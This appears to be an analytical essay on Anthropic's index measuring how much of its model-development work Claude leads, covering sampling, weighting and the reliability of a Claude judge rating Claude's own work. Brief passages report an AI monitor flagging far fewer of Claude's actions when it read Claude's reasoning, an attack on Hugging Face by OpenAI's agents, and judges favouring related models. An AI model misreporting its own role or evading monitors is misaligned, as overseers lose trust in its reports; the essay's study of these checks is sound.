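Anthropic's earlier study of the same workforce, *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (2025), drew instead on a survey of 132 engineers and researchers, 53 long interviews and records of how staff used Claude Code. People can describe work they never wrote down and explain why they did it. But they forget things, and asking hundreds of them to list every task each week would be tiresome. An agent can read the records of far more people and apply the same instructions to each.

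Reconstructing weeks from records has its own bias, because some work leaves more of a record than other work. Debugging leaves a long trail of error messages, questions and proposed fixes. A researcher who spends two days thinking about a strange result and then settles the matter with a colleague over lunch may leave one line in a chat, or nothing. People do most of this kind of work, and it often determines what everyone else does next. If the reconstructed weeks include too little of it, the AI-led share will be too high.

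### What each list is likely to miss

Anthropic's list is about six times as long as Epoch AI's, counting Anthropic's finest nodes against Epoch AI's sixty-odd tasks. How each list was made matters more than its length. Epoch AI's researchers started with the research cycle and worked out what had to happen at each stage, while Anthropic started with thousands of things its staff had done and grouped them.

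A list made from records is much harder to skew towards the tasks an outsider thinks of. Anthropic's includes dull and peculiar jobs that no published paper mentions. But it describes one company in one month. If a large training run was under way in July, the sample will contain a lot of monitoring, and if the company was between runs, it will contain more planning and data preparation. Epoch AI's list covers both kinds of work because its researchers could include a task without observing anyone doing it.

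Rare work is the most likely to escape Anthropic's sample. Suppose that each week's draw is independent and that a certain kind of task occupies someone in *n* person-weeks during July, where one person doing it in one week counts as one. The chance that the sample includes it at least once is

1 − 0.8<sup>*n*</sup>

because each person-week has an 80% chance of being left out. If ten people do the task in a given week, the chance is 89%. If one person does it in one week, the chance is 20%. A decision that a single research leader makes once a quarter also has to fall in July, which brings the chance down to about 7%.

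The sample is large enough to cover debugging, which dozens of people do every week, but it may be too small to cover decisions about what the next model should be good at. Such decisions tend to be rare and involve few people, and Anthropic says they are where Claude is weakest. Several people usually discuss a big decision, which makes it more likely that the sample includes one of them. Still, the list probably covers routine work better than it covers the most senior work, which would also raise the AI-led share.

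The choice of departments also determines which work is counted. Epoch AI's list includes keeping finished models running for the public, but at Anthropic some of that work may belong to teams outside model development. The same may be true of buying chips, securing the computers and preparing data through outside contractors. These exclusions don't make the choice wrong, since any list has to stop somewhere. But if a company moved a heavily automated team into a model-development department and then drew up a new list, its AI-led share could rise even though nobody had changed how they worked.

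### How much each node counts

Even with a perfect list, someone has to decide how much each item counts. Epoch AI quotes the economist David Autor's definition of a task as "a unit of work activity that produces output". Autor's examples include performing a calculation and resolving a discrepancy. A task has no fixed size under this definition, so correcting a typing error and redesigning a training method are both tasks.

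The AI-led share is the total weight of the nodes at AL4 or AL5 divided by the total weight of all nodes. The table applies four possible weights to three invented nodes.

| Invented node | Level | Nodes | Tasks | Hours people spent | Hours people would need without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running experiments | AL3 | 1 | 60 | 200 | 280 |
| Repairing failed jobs | AL4 | 1 | 30 | 40 | 240 |
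| Planning research | AL2 | 1 | 10 | 60 | 80 |
| **AI-led share** | | **33%** | **30%** | **13%** | **40%** |

Only the repairs are at AL4. With the same ratings, their share of the work ranges from 13% to 40%, depending on how work is counted. They are one of three nodes (33%) and 30 of 100 tasks (30%). People spent 40 of their 300 hours on them (13%). Without AI, people would have spent 240 of 600 hours on the same repairs (40%).

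Counting nodes equally is simple, but the result depends on how the work is divided into nodes. Splitting the repairs into data, training and evaluation jobs would put three of five nodes at AL4 and raise the share from 33% to 60%. Splitting the planning into three instead would lower the share to 20%. Epoch AI's rule has a similar side effect because its researchers split tasks that need taste more finely than others. A share that counted each of their tasks equally would give extra weight to work that people still do.

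Counting tasks avoids this, since splitting a node doesn't change the number of tasks. That number depends on how the Claude agent divides a person's week into tasks, so an afternoon of small fixes might count as eight tasks and a week of hard thought as one.

A company could check the hours people spend, at least roughly, but those hours shrink as AI takes over. If people in the example spent only 4 hours on repairs instead of 40, the AI-led share by hours would fall from 13% to under 2%, although Claude was doing more. Work that needed no human hours would have no weight. Anthropic could avoid this by fixing the weights in July along with the list, but repairs would then count for little because AI had already taken over most of the work by July.

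Measuring work by the hours people would need to do it without AI probably comes closest to what most readers imagine when they hear that AI leads a quarter of the work. But those hours have to be estimated, and for work that the company would never have paid people to do, such as running a thousand small checks on every dataset, the estimate can be enormous and means little.

In Anthropic's list, 26% of the finest nodes would be about 98 of 378, and 26% of the tasks would be about 3,900 of 15,000. These could be quite different bodies of work, so readers can't tell how much "a quarter of the work" is without knowing the unit. A change of a few points between measurements is still informative as long as the weights stay the same.

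### What a frozen list gains and loses

Anthropic keeps the July list for the same reason that a statistics office can measure inflation by pricing the same basket of goods every month. Any change in the total must then come from the prices. If the office priced bread and coffee one month and bread and caviar the next, the total would rise even if every shop had kept its prices the same.

The same problem would arise if Anthropic drew up a new list for every measurement. Suppose that AI leads 30 of a laboratory's 100 tasks. Agents then make small software checks so easy to run that the staff add 100 of them, all AI-led. A new list would show AI leading 130 of 200 tasks, or 65%, though work on the original 100 has not changed. A frozen list would still show 30%.

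A new list would also reflect changes in the staff. Wilmers and colleagues report that junior positions have become a smaller share of Anthropic's technical hiring, and that hiring managers increasingly look for autonomy and judgement over technical knowledge. A later sample of weeks would therefore contain more of senior staff's work. If AI leads less of that work, the share of work that AI leads could fall even as AI improved at every task. Freezing the list also avoids this problem.

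A fixed basket goes out of date. Shoppers buy less of what has become expensive, so a price index based on a fixed basket tends to overstate the rise in their cost of living. Similarly, people in a laboratory do more of the work that agents have made easier. Wilmers and colleagues found that Anthropic produced more code per person as agents spread through the company, and that individual employees' output rose after they adopted new AI tools. If the added work is mostly AI-led, a fixed basket will understate how much of the laboratory's current work AI leads.

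The opposite error is also possible, because AI creates work for people. Wilmers and colleagues call keeping track of agents "meta-work". Some of this work existed in July 2026 and should be in the basket, but kinds that appear later will not be included. In an extreme case, the index could stand at 100% because AI led every task on the July list, even though the staff worked full time on jobs that nobody had in July.

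A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, raised this problem before Anthropic published the index. The commenter considered the "fraction of work done by AIs" relatively useless as a measure because having AI changes what work a company does. That is too harsh on a frozen basket, which measures how far AI has taken over the work that Anthropic did in July 2026. But the objection grows stronger with time. After a month, the list probably still describes the company fairly well, but after two years of fast change, it may mostly describe work that no longer matters.

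Tasks that disappear are a more immediate problem, because someone has to decide how to rate them. Suppose the finest nodes count equally, 98 of 378 are AI-led, and 20 of the others vanish because agents no longer need them, like the memos in Epoch AI's example. If Anthropic keeps those nodes at their last rating, the AI-led share stays at 26%. If it removes them, the share rises to 27%. If it treats them as fully automated, the share rises to 31%. Each choice is defensible, so a company could pick the one that produced the trend it wanted. The rule should therefore be public before any nodes disappear.

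Applying the list to an earlier month creates the reverse problem. Anthropic also reported a figure for February, five months before the records behind its list. A July list leaves out work that was done in February but had disappeared by July. It also includes work that may have become common only because agents could do it. In February that work would have been rare and done mostly by people, so its later automation would add to the measured rise. A list drawn up in February might have shown a smaller rise, or a larger one if agents had taken over much of the work that disappeared. Economists face the same ambiguity when they compare prices between two years, and they often address it by calculating the change with each year's basket of goods.

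Statistics offices deal with ageing baskets by replacing them from time to time and pricing the old and new ones in the same month. Anthropic could do likewise. If in some future month the July 2026 basket gave 45% and a new one gave 38%, readers would know that seven points came from the change in the list. The old series would show how automation of familiar work had progressed, and the new one would describe the laboratory as it was. (Joining the two into one continuous line, as is usual for prices, works less well for a share, which can't go above 100%.)

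### Work with no person in it

Anthropic's sample of people's weeks may also have missed work that agents did unattended. In the formula above, work that involves nobody has an *n* of zero, so it has no chance of being sampled.

Suppose an engineer set up an agent in April to inspect new training data every night and remove duplicates. It has worked well, and she has stopped thinking about it. This job is a good candidate for AL5. But in July her messages and documents are about other things, so an agent reconstructing her week would have no reason to list the nightly inspection. It would be no more likely to find the inspection in anyone else's week.

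The gap widens gradually as automation proceeds. A job that ten people share in a given week has an 89% chance of appearing in the sample. Once agents do most of the job and one person supervises, the chance falls to 20%, even if the job produces as much as before. A sample of people therefore tends to miss the most automated work first. This lowers the measured AI-led share, whereas the missing conversations and rare decisions raise it, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

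Anthropic would still find some unattended work. Wilmers and colleagues describe agents that take part in Slack chats and schedule meetings, so agents leave traces in the same records that Anthropic used for its list. People also discuss unattended jobs when they break. Wheatley reports that an agent may delegate dozens of separate tasks to other agents, but if a person asked for the project, it should still appear in that person's work for the week, even if the separate tasks do not.

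The gap still weakens the finding that no work had reached AL5. IT之家 reports that Claude did not operate with full autonomy in any of the work that Anthropic *measured*, and all of that work was part of some employee's week. AL5 is even harder to find because the rating applies to whole nodes. If agents run half the jobs in a category unattended and people take part in the other half, the category as a whole isn't autonomous. A category can reach AL5 only when people take part in almost none of its work, and a sample of people is then unlikely to include it.

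The finding is therefore compatible with a fair amount of unattended work at Anthropic in July. Nightly data inspections, for example, are easy to overlook because little depends on anyone noticing them. The finding is stronger evidence against the more alarming possibility that AI was setting the direction of research with no one involved. That would change what hundreds of people did next, and they would probably mention it in their messages.

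The frozen list becomes an advantage in later measurements. A node stays in the basket after people no longer work on it, so the index can record work from the July list reaching AL5. If Anthropic drew a new sample of staff each time, a category would tend to drop off the list just as it lost its last supervisor. The frozen list still misses work that had already lost its last supervisor before July.

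A second sample, of agent sessions rather than people, would help to fill that gap. Anthropic has the records for it. IT之家 reports that the company analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August to see how well its monitoring worked. It could pick a few hundred agent sessions at random and trace each one to the person who requested it. If 10 sessions out of 200 led to no person active that month and matched no node in the basket, about 5% of sessions would lie outside the index. The share of work outside it could differ, since a session can be a ten-second check or a week-long experiment, but the sample would show whether the omission was minor or serious. Wilmers and colleagues found six hours of agent work for every employee hour, but that figure counts only interactive sessions, so it can't show how much work the index misses.

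## How each piece of work gets its level

Two instances of Claude set the automation level for each category in the task basket. The first, a research agent, gathers evidence of how people and other agents do that kind of work. The second, the judge, reads the evidence and chooses a level from AL0 to AL5. Epoch AI's researchers could rate about sixty tasks on their own judgement, but Anthropic has hundreds of categories and rates them again at every measurement.

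### The research agent and the judge

The evidence comes from internal records of the work. Suppose the category is debugging evaluation jobs, and the research agent finds 40 conversations about failed jobs. In 30 of them, an engineer gives Claude the error message, asks for a fix and approves it after a correction or two. In the other 10, the engineer tells Claude which file to open, then which setting to change, and so on until the job runs. The judge compares the conversations with the level descriptions and finds that the 30 fit AL4 and the 10 fit AL3. Since the category gets a single rating, AL4 is the natural choice.

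Real records are rarely this clear. To choose between AL3 and AL4, the judge needs to know who picked the method, and a message that reads "fixed, please review" doesn't show that. The judge also depends on what the research agent selected. If the agent found only the 10 closely directed conversations, even a flawless judge would choose AL3.

Separating the search from the rating makes such errors easier to trace. If the judge rates the same evidence twice and gives different levels, the judging is unstable. The search is unstable if the judge is consistent but two searches for the same category lead it to different levels. An outsider could also rate the same evidence with a different judge, which would be impossible if one instance searched and rated in a single step.

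Months before July 2026 are harder to rate, because nobody can now observe how people did the work on July's list in those months. The evidence has to come from memory or from what people and agents wrote at the time. A document from July might describe a team's current routine as if it had always worked that way, which would make February look more automated than it was. The opposite error could occur if the judge can see that the evidence is from February. An assumption that there was less automation then may bias it towards lower levels in doubtful cases, which would exaggerate the rise since then.

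Anthropic could test for the second error by removing the dates from the evidence before the judge reads it. It could also rate August again next February, using only the records that remain, and compare the result with the original rating. A large difference would mean that ratings made months later aren't comparable with ratings made at the time.

Replacing the judge with a newer Claude could create a false trend in the levels, because the new model may apply the rubric differently. A newer research agent may also find evidence that the old one missed. The simplest safeguard is to have the old and new versions rate the same month's work, so that readers can tell changes in the work from changes in the rating system.

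### The comparison with staff

To check the judge model, Anthropic asked employees to rate categories of work in their own areas without seeing the evidence the model had used. The model and an employee chose the same level 59% of the time, while two employees chose the same level 35% of the time. The model's rating was within one level of the employee's in 97% of cases.

Withholding the evidence from employees was sensible. If they had read Claude's account of their work first, they might have deferred to it, as the analysts in Anthropic's October trial deferred to their agent, and their agreement would have meant little.

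The precaution has a drawback, because the judge and the employee may be basing their ratings on different facts. Suppose the judge chooses AL4 and an engineer chooses AL3. The engineer may know about a planning conversation that left no record, or she may agree about what happened but think that her two corrections amounted to close direction. Anthropic could distinguish these cases by showing employees the evidence, but not the judge's level, then asking for a second rating and keeping both. If most disagreements disappeared, missing facts would have caused them, but if most remained, the rubric would be the more likely problem.

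Employees aren't a perfect standard either. Like many of the analysts in that trial, they may overestimate their own part and rate their work as less automated than it is. They also see only part of what their agents do, because agents produce more than people can easily read, as Wilmers and colleagues found. But people at a company that sells AI may like to think of themselves as advanced users, which would push their ratings up.

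The precision of the three percentages depends on the number of ratings. An observed agreement of 59% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way with 100 independent ratings, and about 3 points with 1,000. Several ratings from one person add less precision than the same number from different people, since someone who reads the rubric generously will probably do so every time.

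### How much agreement chance would produce

Two raters can often agree without knowing anything about the work. If two people each call "heads" for nine coins out of ten without looking, they will give the same answer 82% of the time (both say heads 81% of the time and both say tails 1% of the time). Only agreement beyond the rate expected by chance is informative.

For the automation levels, let *p*<sub>k</sub> be the share of work that the judge puts at level *k*, and *q*<sub>k</sub> the share that employees put there. If the two ratings of each piece of work were unrelated, they would match with probability

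*p*<sub>0</sub>*q*<sub>0</sub> + *p*<sub>1</sub>*q*<sub>1</sub> + … + *p*<sub>5</sub>*q*<sub>5</sub>

According to Park, Anthropic's results for August put 26% of the work at AL4, none at AL5 and more than 90% at AL3 or higher. A split of 9% at AL2, 65% at AL3 and 26% at AL4 fits these figures, and the calculations below use it as the judge's split. They also assume that the work in the staff comparison resembled the whole basket. The employees' split requires a separate assumption, which heavily affects the result.

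Assumption A is that employees spread their ratings across the levels exactly as the judge does. The probability of a match by chance is then 0.09² + 0.65² + 0.26², or about 50%. The raters are more than one level apart only when one chooses AL2 and the other AL4, which has a probability of 2 × 0.09 × 0.26, or about 5%. About 95% of pairs would therefore be within one level by chance alone.

**Assumption B** is that employees spread their ratings more widely, with 10% at AL1, 25% at AL2, 40% at AL3 and 25% at AL4. The chance of a match is then 0.09 × 0.25 + 0.65 × 0.40 + 0.26 × 0.25, or about 35%. About 82% of the pairs would be within one level.

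| Comparison | Reported | By chance under A | By chance under B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge and employee, same level | 59% | 50% | 35% |
| Judge and employee, within one level | 97% | 95% | 82% |
| Two employees, same level | 35% | 50% | 30% |

Under assumption A, the 97% is only two points better than chance, even though it looks like the strongest of the three results. When nearly all ratings fall on three neighbouring levels, raters have little room to differ by more than one level.

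Statisticians often correct for chance with Cohen's kappa, which divides the improvement over chance by the largest improvement possible. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Under assumption A, the judge gains 9 points out of a possible 50, for a kappa of about 0.18, which is somewhat better than chance. Under assumption B, it gains 24 out of 65, for a kappa of about 0.37, which is moderately better than chance.

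The real judge can also be compared with one that reads nothing and always answers AL3. Under assumption A, the AL3-only judge would match employees 65% of the time, more often than the real judge, and would always be within one level. Under assumption B, it would match them 40% of the time and be within one level 90% of the time, which is clearly worse than the real judge.

The low agreement between employees is evidence against assumption A. Two people who know the same work should agree at least as often as two people rating at random. If employees' ratings were as concentrated as the judge's, random ratings would match 50% of the time, but real pairs matched only 35%. Unless the sample was small or unusual, employees must have spread their ratings more widely than the judge.

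Assumption B doesn't fit exactly either. It puts 10% of employees' ratings at AL1, where only an AL2 from the judge would be within one level, and the judge gives AL2 to 9% of the work. To reach 97% overall, at least seven of those ten percentage points would have to fall on work that the judge put at AL2. That is possible, but it would be something of a coincidence. The employees' real distribution may lie between the two assumptions.

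Settling the matter requires the full table of paired ratings, showing how many cases received each combination of judge and employee levels. Anyone could then calculate the true rate of chance agreement and see which way the errors run. The two ratings were exactly one level apart in 38% of pairs, but the three percentages don't show whether the judge usually rated higher or lower than employees. The direction matters most at the border between AL3 and AL4, because only disagreements across it affect the 26% headline. A judge that often confused AL2 with AL3 but reliably recognised AL4 would be good enough for that figure, even if its overall agreement with employees were mediocre.

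### Why people agree less with each other

A model often agrees with people more than they agree with each other when its ratings are steadier than theirs. Similarly, if two people guess the temperature of a room, each guess will usually be closer to the thermometer's reading than to the other guess. The difference between the guesses includes both people's errors, while the difference between a guess and the reading includes little more than one person's error.

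Employees' ratings may vary for several reasons. One engineer may hand whole problems to Claude while a colleague directs it step by step, and each will tend to rate the category from personal experience. One employee may take "most of the task" to mean just over half, and another may take it to mean nearly everything. The research agent can collect evidence from employees with different experiences, and the judge can apply one reading of the rubric to all of it.

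The reported figures roughly fit this explanation. Suppose that in each category 59% of employees choose the most popular level, and that the judge always chooses it too. The judge will then agree with a randomly chosen employee 59% of the time. Two employees will both choose the most popular level 35% of the time (0.59 × 0.59).

The match is less exact than it looks, because two employees can also agree on a level other than the most popular one. If the remaining 41% of ratings split evenly between the level above and the level below, these agreements add about 8 percentage points, which raises the expected agreement between employees to 43%. An uneven split or differences between categories would raise it further. The employees in Anthropic's comparison therefore disagreed with each other more often than the judge's rate of agreement with them would suggest.

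Luck could easily explain an eight-point gap if there were 50 pairs of employees, but probably not if there were 500. In that case, the pairs would have to differ in some way from the ratings used to test the judge. For instance, categories in which two employees were available may be broader than others and cover more varied work. It would help to see the agreement between employees and the agreement with the judge for the same categories.

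If employees generally overlook how much an agent shapes their choices, the judge could be close to the average employee and make the same mistake. The low agreement between employees also limits how much their answers can reveal about the judge. Under assumption B, they agreed only five points more often than chance would predict, which suggests that the rubric leaves a lot open to interpretation.

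### When Claude grades Claude

The most obvious objection to the procedure is that Claude rates its own share of the work. Claude also wrote many of the records, searched them and selected the evidence. The same model tends to repeat its mistakes, so an error at one stage may go unnoticed at the next. Anthropic acknowledges this weakness.

Companies now often use language models to grade the answers of other models, and researchers are increasingly studying how these judges fail. Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, summarises guidance that Google issued in October. Judges can favour longer answers, change their verdict when someone reorders the options, and give too much weight to grammar and formatting. They may also give higher scores to answers from related models.

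These findings are mostly about rating the quality of answers, whereas the index's judge decides who did what. Some of the same biases could still affect it. Agents write long reports of their work, while an engineer may settle the crucial point in a few words, so a judge that gives more weight to longer text would credit the agent with too much. A bias toward related models could have a similar effect if the judge gave more weight to Claude's description of its own role than to a person's description of theirs.

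Anthropic could test for such favouritism by taking the evidence for a few hundred categories, replacing Claude's name with that of another company's model, and having the judge rate them again. The levels should stay the same, because the work would be the same. A second test could swap the names of the person and the agent in records where both had made similar contributions. If ratings rose more when Claude's name was on the larger part than they fell when a person's was, the judge would be treating the two unequally. Reordering the same evidence would test for the order effect that Google describes.

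A judge may also trust an agent's explanation of its actions too much. Klain (2026), in *Confidently Incorrect*, describes an Anthropic incident review in which an AI monitor flagged about 1% of Claude's actions when it could read Claude's reasoning, but about 50% when it saw only the actions and their results. Automation ratings could go wrong in the same way if an agent wrote "I identified the cause and chose a fix" after an engineer had suggested both. It would be safer to give the judge the original requests, edits and approvals without the agent's summary.

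A judge may also apply a rule differently when the rubric contains other rules. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*. In one example, an AI had told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks, without recommending a doctor. When Claude Haiku 5.5 checked this answer against a single rule about regulated advice, it found a violation. When it checked the answer against a full set of rules that included the same one, it found no violation.

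The judges were almost always more lenient with the larger set, and for every model tested, the inconsistency grew with the number of rules. Clearer rules and further training of the judge helped, but prompting the models to reason in a structured way didn't reliably help. The automation scale is much shorter than the rulebooks in that study, and choosing a level is a different task from spotting a violation, so the effect may be small here. But AL4 combines several conditions, and a judge reading all six level descriptions at once could overlook one of those conditions.

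Anthropic could guard against this by having the judge first answer separate questions about who set the goal, who chose the method, who did most of the work, and who approved it. A program could then compare the answers with the chosen level. A category rated AL4 in which people had chosen every method would go back for review.

### Other judges and other evidence

One remedy for self-grading is to have a model from another company repeat the ratings. Park lists this and third-party checks among the requirements for verifying the index from outside. The new judge would not be related to Claude, which would remove that source of bias. If it gave much lower levels based on the same evidence, readers would have reason to suspect the original judge.

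Agreement between the two would be less informative than it might seem. Companies train their models on much of the same text, and the models can make the same mistakes. In work for Amazon, Podkopaev (2026), in *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?*, recommends giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated, so that a panel reflects a real diversity of views. The effect can be large. By a standard formula for averages, *n* equally good judges whose errors have a correlation of *r* are worth

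*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent judges. Three judges with a correlation of 0.8 are worth about 1.15, so the second and third add very little. With a correlation of 0.3, they are worth nearly two.

If Claude had gathered the evidence, any gaps in it would also affect a second judge's assessment. To test the whole procedure, the other company's model would have to search the records as well. Anthropic would then have to give a competitor's model access to internal messages and code, which it might reasonably refuse to do unless the model ran entirely on Anthropic's own computers.

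The outside evaluators whom Anthropic plans to bring in could interview staff, read a random sample of the evidence and rate it themselves. They couldn't read everything, so they would probably use AI to help. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes how METR used AI to investigate the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. METR had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (tokens are the short pieces of text that language models process). It spent roughly $400,000 on AI analysis and said the agents it relied on were often unreliable.

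Better access doesn't remove every ambiguity. After examining Anthropic in the autumn, METR wrote that much of the evidence it had to withhold had "multiple plausible interpretations". When evaluators disagree about a category, it may be because the scale allows more than one answer, as Anthropic's employees found.

Some evidence, such as telemetry (data that software records automatically), doesn't depend on anyone's account. In a separate study of how people use its AI, Anthropic had a model read each session's transcript and label the kind of work, then compared the labels with telemetry. More than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code showed code changes in the telemetry. That is a good result, but it doesn't show how many sessions with code changes the model labelled as something else.

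A similar comparison for the index could use the number of instructions a person gave during a job, the share of the agent's changes that the person altered or rejected, and the time the agent waited for an answer when it requested approval. If the judge puts a category at AL4 but engineers interrupted the agent every few minutes, the rating is probably too high. Telemetry can't show whether an interruption changed the course of the work or only corrected a file name, so someone would still have to read a sample of cases. But they could use the telemetry to find the ratings most likely to be wrong, without relying on Claude's prose or an employee's memory.

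## What the first results show

Anthropic's first published ratings are for August 2026. Claude led 26% of the measured work, more than 90% was at AL3 or higher, and none was at AL5. AL3 therefore accounted for between 64% and 74% of the work, and AL0 to AL2 together for less than 10%.

AL3 was therefore the usual level at Anthropic in August, with Claude doing large chunks of the work and a person making the decisions. Work that people did mostly themselves, with little or no help, had become rare. The zero at AL5 deserves more caution than the other figures, because a list built from employees' work weeks can easily miss work that no employee took part in.

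### The rise since February

IT之家 reports that the AI-led share was under 1% in February. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next*, a Reuters story, gives 1% for March. These figures can both be right, since the share could have risen between the two months. Either way, it grew by about 25 percentage points in five or six months.

According to KSL, Anthropic will publish the measures regularly. But EconoTimes' *Claude Rated “Lead” for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* still used the August figures on 17 October, and they appear to have still been the latest published in early December.

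Staff changed models several times during the rise. Anthropic's June report tracks how well Claude did in employees' coding sessions with models including Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview (first in a staff-only version) and Opus 4.7. Opus 4.6 or its predecessor probably did much of the work in February. In March, Anthropic asked 130 people from its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview, so many of them must already have been using it when the AI-led share was about 1%. Access to a stronger model didn't raise the share immediately. Staff may have needed time before they trusted it with whole jobs, or later models may have caused the rise. The report's session data ends in May, so it doesn't show which models were behind the summer's increase.

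The 26% also combines very different kinds of work, from repairing failed jobs to planning research. Compute figures for one week in July give a clue to how they differ. Safety research used 6% of all the compute for AI research and development but 12% of the compute for the AI-led part, so the AI-led share of its compute was about twice that of everything else. For example, if AI-led work used 10 of every 100 units, it used 1.2 of safety research's 6 units (20%) and 8.8 of the other 94 (9%). The ratio would be the same if AI-led work used 5 units or 20.

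Compute is a poor measure of how many tasks Claude leads, so these results don't show that it leads safety research twice as often as other research. If people closely directed a few large runs to train more capable models, those runs could account for the whole difference, even with Claude leading the same proportion of tasks in both areas. KSL also reports that Anthropic classified compute as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally, which makes both safety figures conservative.

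### Why the share can jump while AI improves steadily

The AI-led share could have risen from under 1% to 26% in half a year without a sudden change in what Claude could do, because it counts only work that has passed a threshold. Similarly, if most pupils in a school score just below the pass mark, a small improvement in everyone's marks can double the number who pass.

Suppose, for example, that each category of work in the index has a score for how far Claude has taken it over. The scores form a bell curve, with most categories near the average, and a category is at AL4 if its score is above a fixed line. Every score rises by the same amount each month, so the curve moves to the right without changing shape.

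Let *d* be the distance from the average up to the line, in standard deviations (the usual measure of how spread out the scores are). The share of work above the line is

1 − Φ(*d*)

where Φ(*d*) is the proportion of a bell curve that lies below that point. A share of 1% corresponds to a *d* of 2.33, and a share of 26% to a *d* of 0.64. The curve has therefore moved by about 1.7 standard deviations. If it moved the same distance again, the average would be 1.04 standard deviations above the line, and about 85% of the work would be at AL4. The first move added 25 percentage points, while the second, equally large, would add 59.

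The line for AL3 is further to the left. If 90% of the work was above that line in August, the line was 1.28 standard deviations below the average. Moving the curve back by 1.7 standard deviations puts 34% of the work at AL3 or higher when the AI-led share was 1%. If that share was a full 1% in February, 34% is the February figure. If it didn't reach 1% until March, as KSL's figure suggests, the February figure is about 23%. The table assumes March, with the curve moving 0.34 standard deviations a month.

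| Month in 2026 | AL4 or higher in the example | AL3 or higher in the example |
|---|---|---|
| February | 0.4% | 23% |
| March | 1% | 34% |
| April | 2% | 47% |
| May | 5% | 61% |
| June | 9% | 73% |
| July | 16% | 83% |
| August | 26% | 90% |

In this example, the AL4 column gains less than one point between February and March and about ten between July and August, even though the underlying progress does not speed up. Growth in the AL3 column slows over the same summer, so someone who followed only that column might report that automation at Anthropic was levelling off.

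These numbers are an illustration, not a forecast, but readers can check them against Anthropic's monthly chart. If roughly a quarter to a third of the work was at AL3 or higher in February, as the example predicts, a single steady slide is a reasonable description. If the true figure was 70%, that share would have moved by only about 0.8 standard deviations while the AL4 share moved by at least 1.7, so something must have pushed work across the AL4 threshold in particular. A new tool for handing over whole jobs could explain this, as could a judge biased against rating work from earlier months as AL4.

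The chart can also help distinguish steady improvement from acceleration. When each month's share is converted into a value of *d*, steady improvement appears as equal steps and acceleration as growing steps. The earliest months are of little use for this because "under 1%" could mean 0.9% or 0.1%. Those values differ by about 0.7 standard deviations, which is over 40% of the whole movement from 1% to 26%.

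Some separate evidence suggests that the underlying change was gradual. In June, Anthropic reported that the rate at which staff corrected, redirected or took over from Claude mid-task had been falling steadily for a year. On the most open-ended tasks, Claude's success rate reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. A session counted as a success only if Claude clearly did what the user wanted without corrections. So Claude was getting better at the kind of work AL4 describes for months before the AI-led share was high enough to notice. However, the mix of tasks changed over time, and the evidence isn't fully independent because a Claude judge also decided which sessions had succeeded.

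Rating whole categories can make the jump even sharper. Say there are 100 equal categories, and in each one Claude leads 45% of jobs while people direct the rest step by step. If the judge goes by what is most common, every category gets AL3. If Claude later leads 55% of jobs in each category, every category gets AL4. The proportion of jobs that Claude leads has risen by ten percentage points, but the AI-led share has gone from 0% to 100%. Real categories differ and wouldn't all switch at once, but each one that switches adds its full weight to the AI-led share.

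People have extended the trend anyway. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, extrapolated Anthropic's data and estimated that Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027, with near full automation plausible by the end of that year. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the calculation as another sign that time is short (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

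The forecast for such a date depends heavily on the curve used. The share was 1% in March and 26% in August. A straight line through those points reaches 51% in January 2027, and the bell curve reaches 85%. Constant percentage growth would multiply the share by 26 again, to an impossible 676%. Two or three points are too few to tell which curve is right, and even the full monthly series covers only half a year.

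Near full automation is harder to extrapolate than AI leadership because no category has reached AL5 yet. If the 378 finest categories count equally and none is above the AL5 line, then under the bell curve that line is at least 2.8 standard deviations above the August average. At the example's speed, the average category would need eight months or more to reach it. But the results don't set a maximum distance, so the line could just as well be five standard deviations away. The last few decisions that people make could also be of a kind that steady improvement can't automate at all.

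### How rating errors move the headline

These calculations all assume the ratings are correct, but the judge and Anthropic's employees chose the same level only 59% of the time. Confusing AL3 with AL4 affects the headline result most, and these errors don't cancel out even when the judge is equally likely to err in either direction.

Suppose the true split is 20% at AL4 and 70% at AL3, and that the judge puts 15% of each on the wrong side of the boundary. It correctly keeps 17 of the 20 points at AL4 and wrongly adds 10.5 of the 70 points from AL3. The measured AI-led share is

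0.85 × 20% + 0.15 × 70% = 27.5%

which is more than a third too high. AL3 is so much larger that the same error rate moves far more work up than down.

The same calculation can estimate the true AI-led share from the reported 26%. If AL3 and AL4 together make up 90% of the work and the judge misclassifies the same fraction of each, the true share is about 24% at an error rate of 5%, 21% at 10%, and 18% at 15%. The range is wider if the judge makes only one kind of mistake. The true share would be about 15% if the judge wrongly promoted 15% of AL3 work and never demoted anything, and about 31% if it wrongly demoted 15% of AL4 work and never promoted anything.

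The low reading at the start of the series limits how often the judge could have made the first of these mistakes, rating AL3 work as AL4. If 34% of the work was at AL3 or higher when the AI-led share was 1%, a judge that rated 15% of AL3 work as AL4 would have reported about 5% at AL4, even if Claude had led none of the work. To report 1%, the judge can't have made this mistake on more than about 3% of AL3 work. So it was not assigning AL4 ratings to AL3 work at random.

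The judge could still have made more such mistakes in August, because a judge is most likely to err on work close to the line. In the bell-curve example, about 9% of the work was within a quarter of a standard deviation below the AL4 line in August, up from about 1% in March. The judge may also have been stricter with the earlier months, for which it had less evidence.

The rise is therefore much more certain than the exact figure. An error rate of 15% in August would make the true share 15% or 18% instead of 26%, but that would still be a large increase from almost nothing. Errors could account for the whole increase only if the judge had treated the months very differently. But a difference between 26% and, say, 22% at another laboratory might only mean that two judges drew the boundary in slightly different places.

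### Common misreadings

Campbell sensibly put "leads" in quotation marks in the headline to show that the word is a label from a scale. EconoTimes explained more explicitly that the figures describe AI's role in Anthropic's own work and don't compare its performance with that of human researchers. But it mistakenly wrote that no *task* was fully autonomous. The ratings apply to categories, and a category at AL4 can contain tasks that ran from start to finish without human help.

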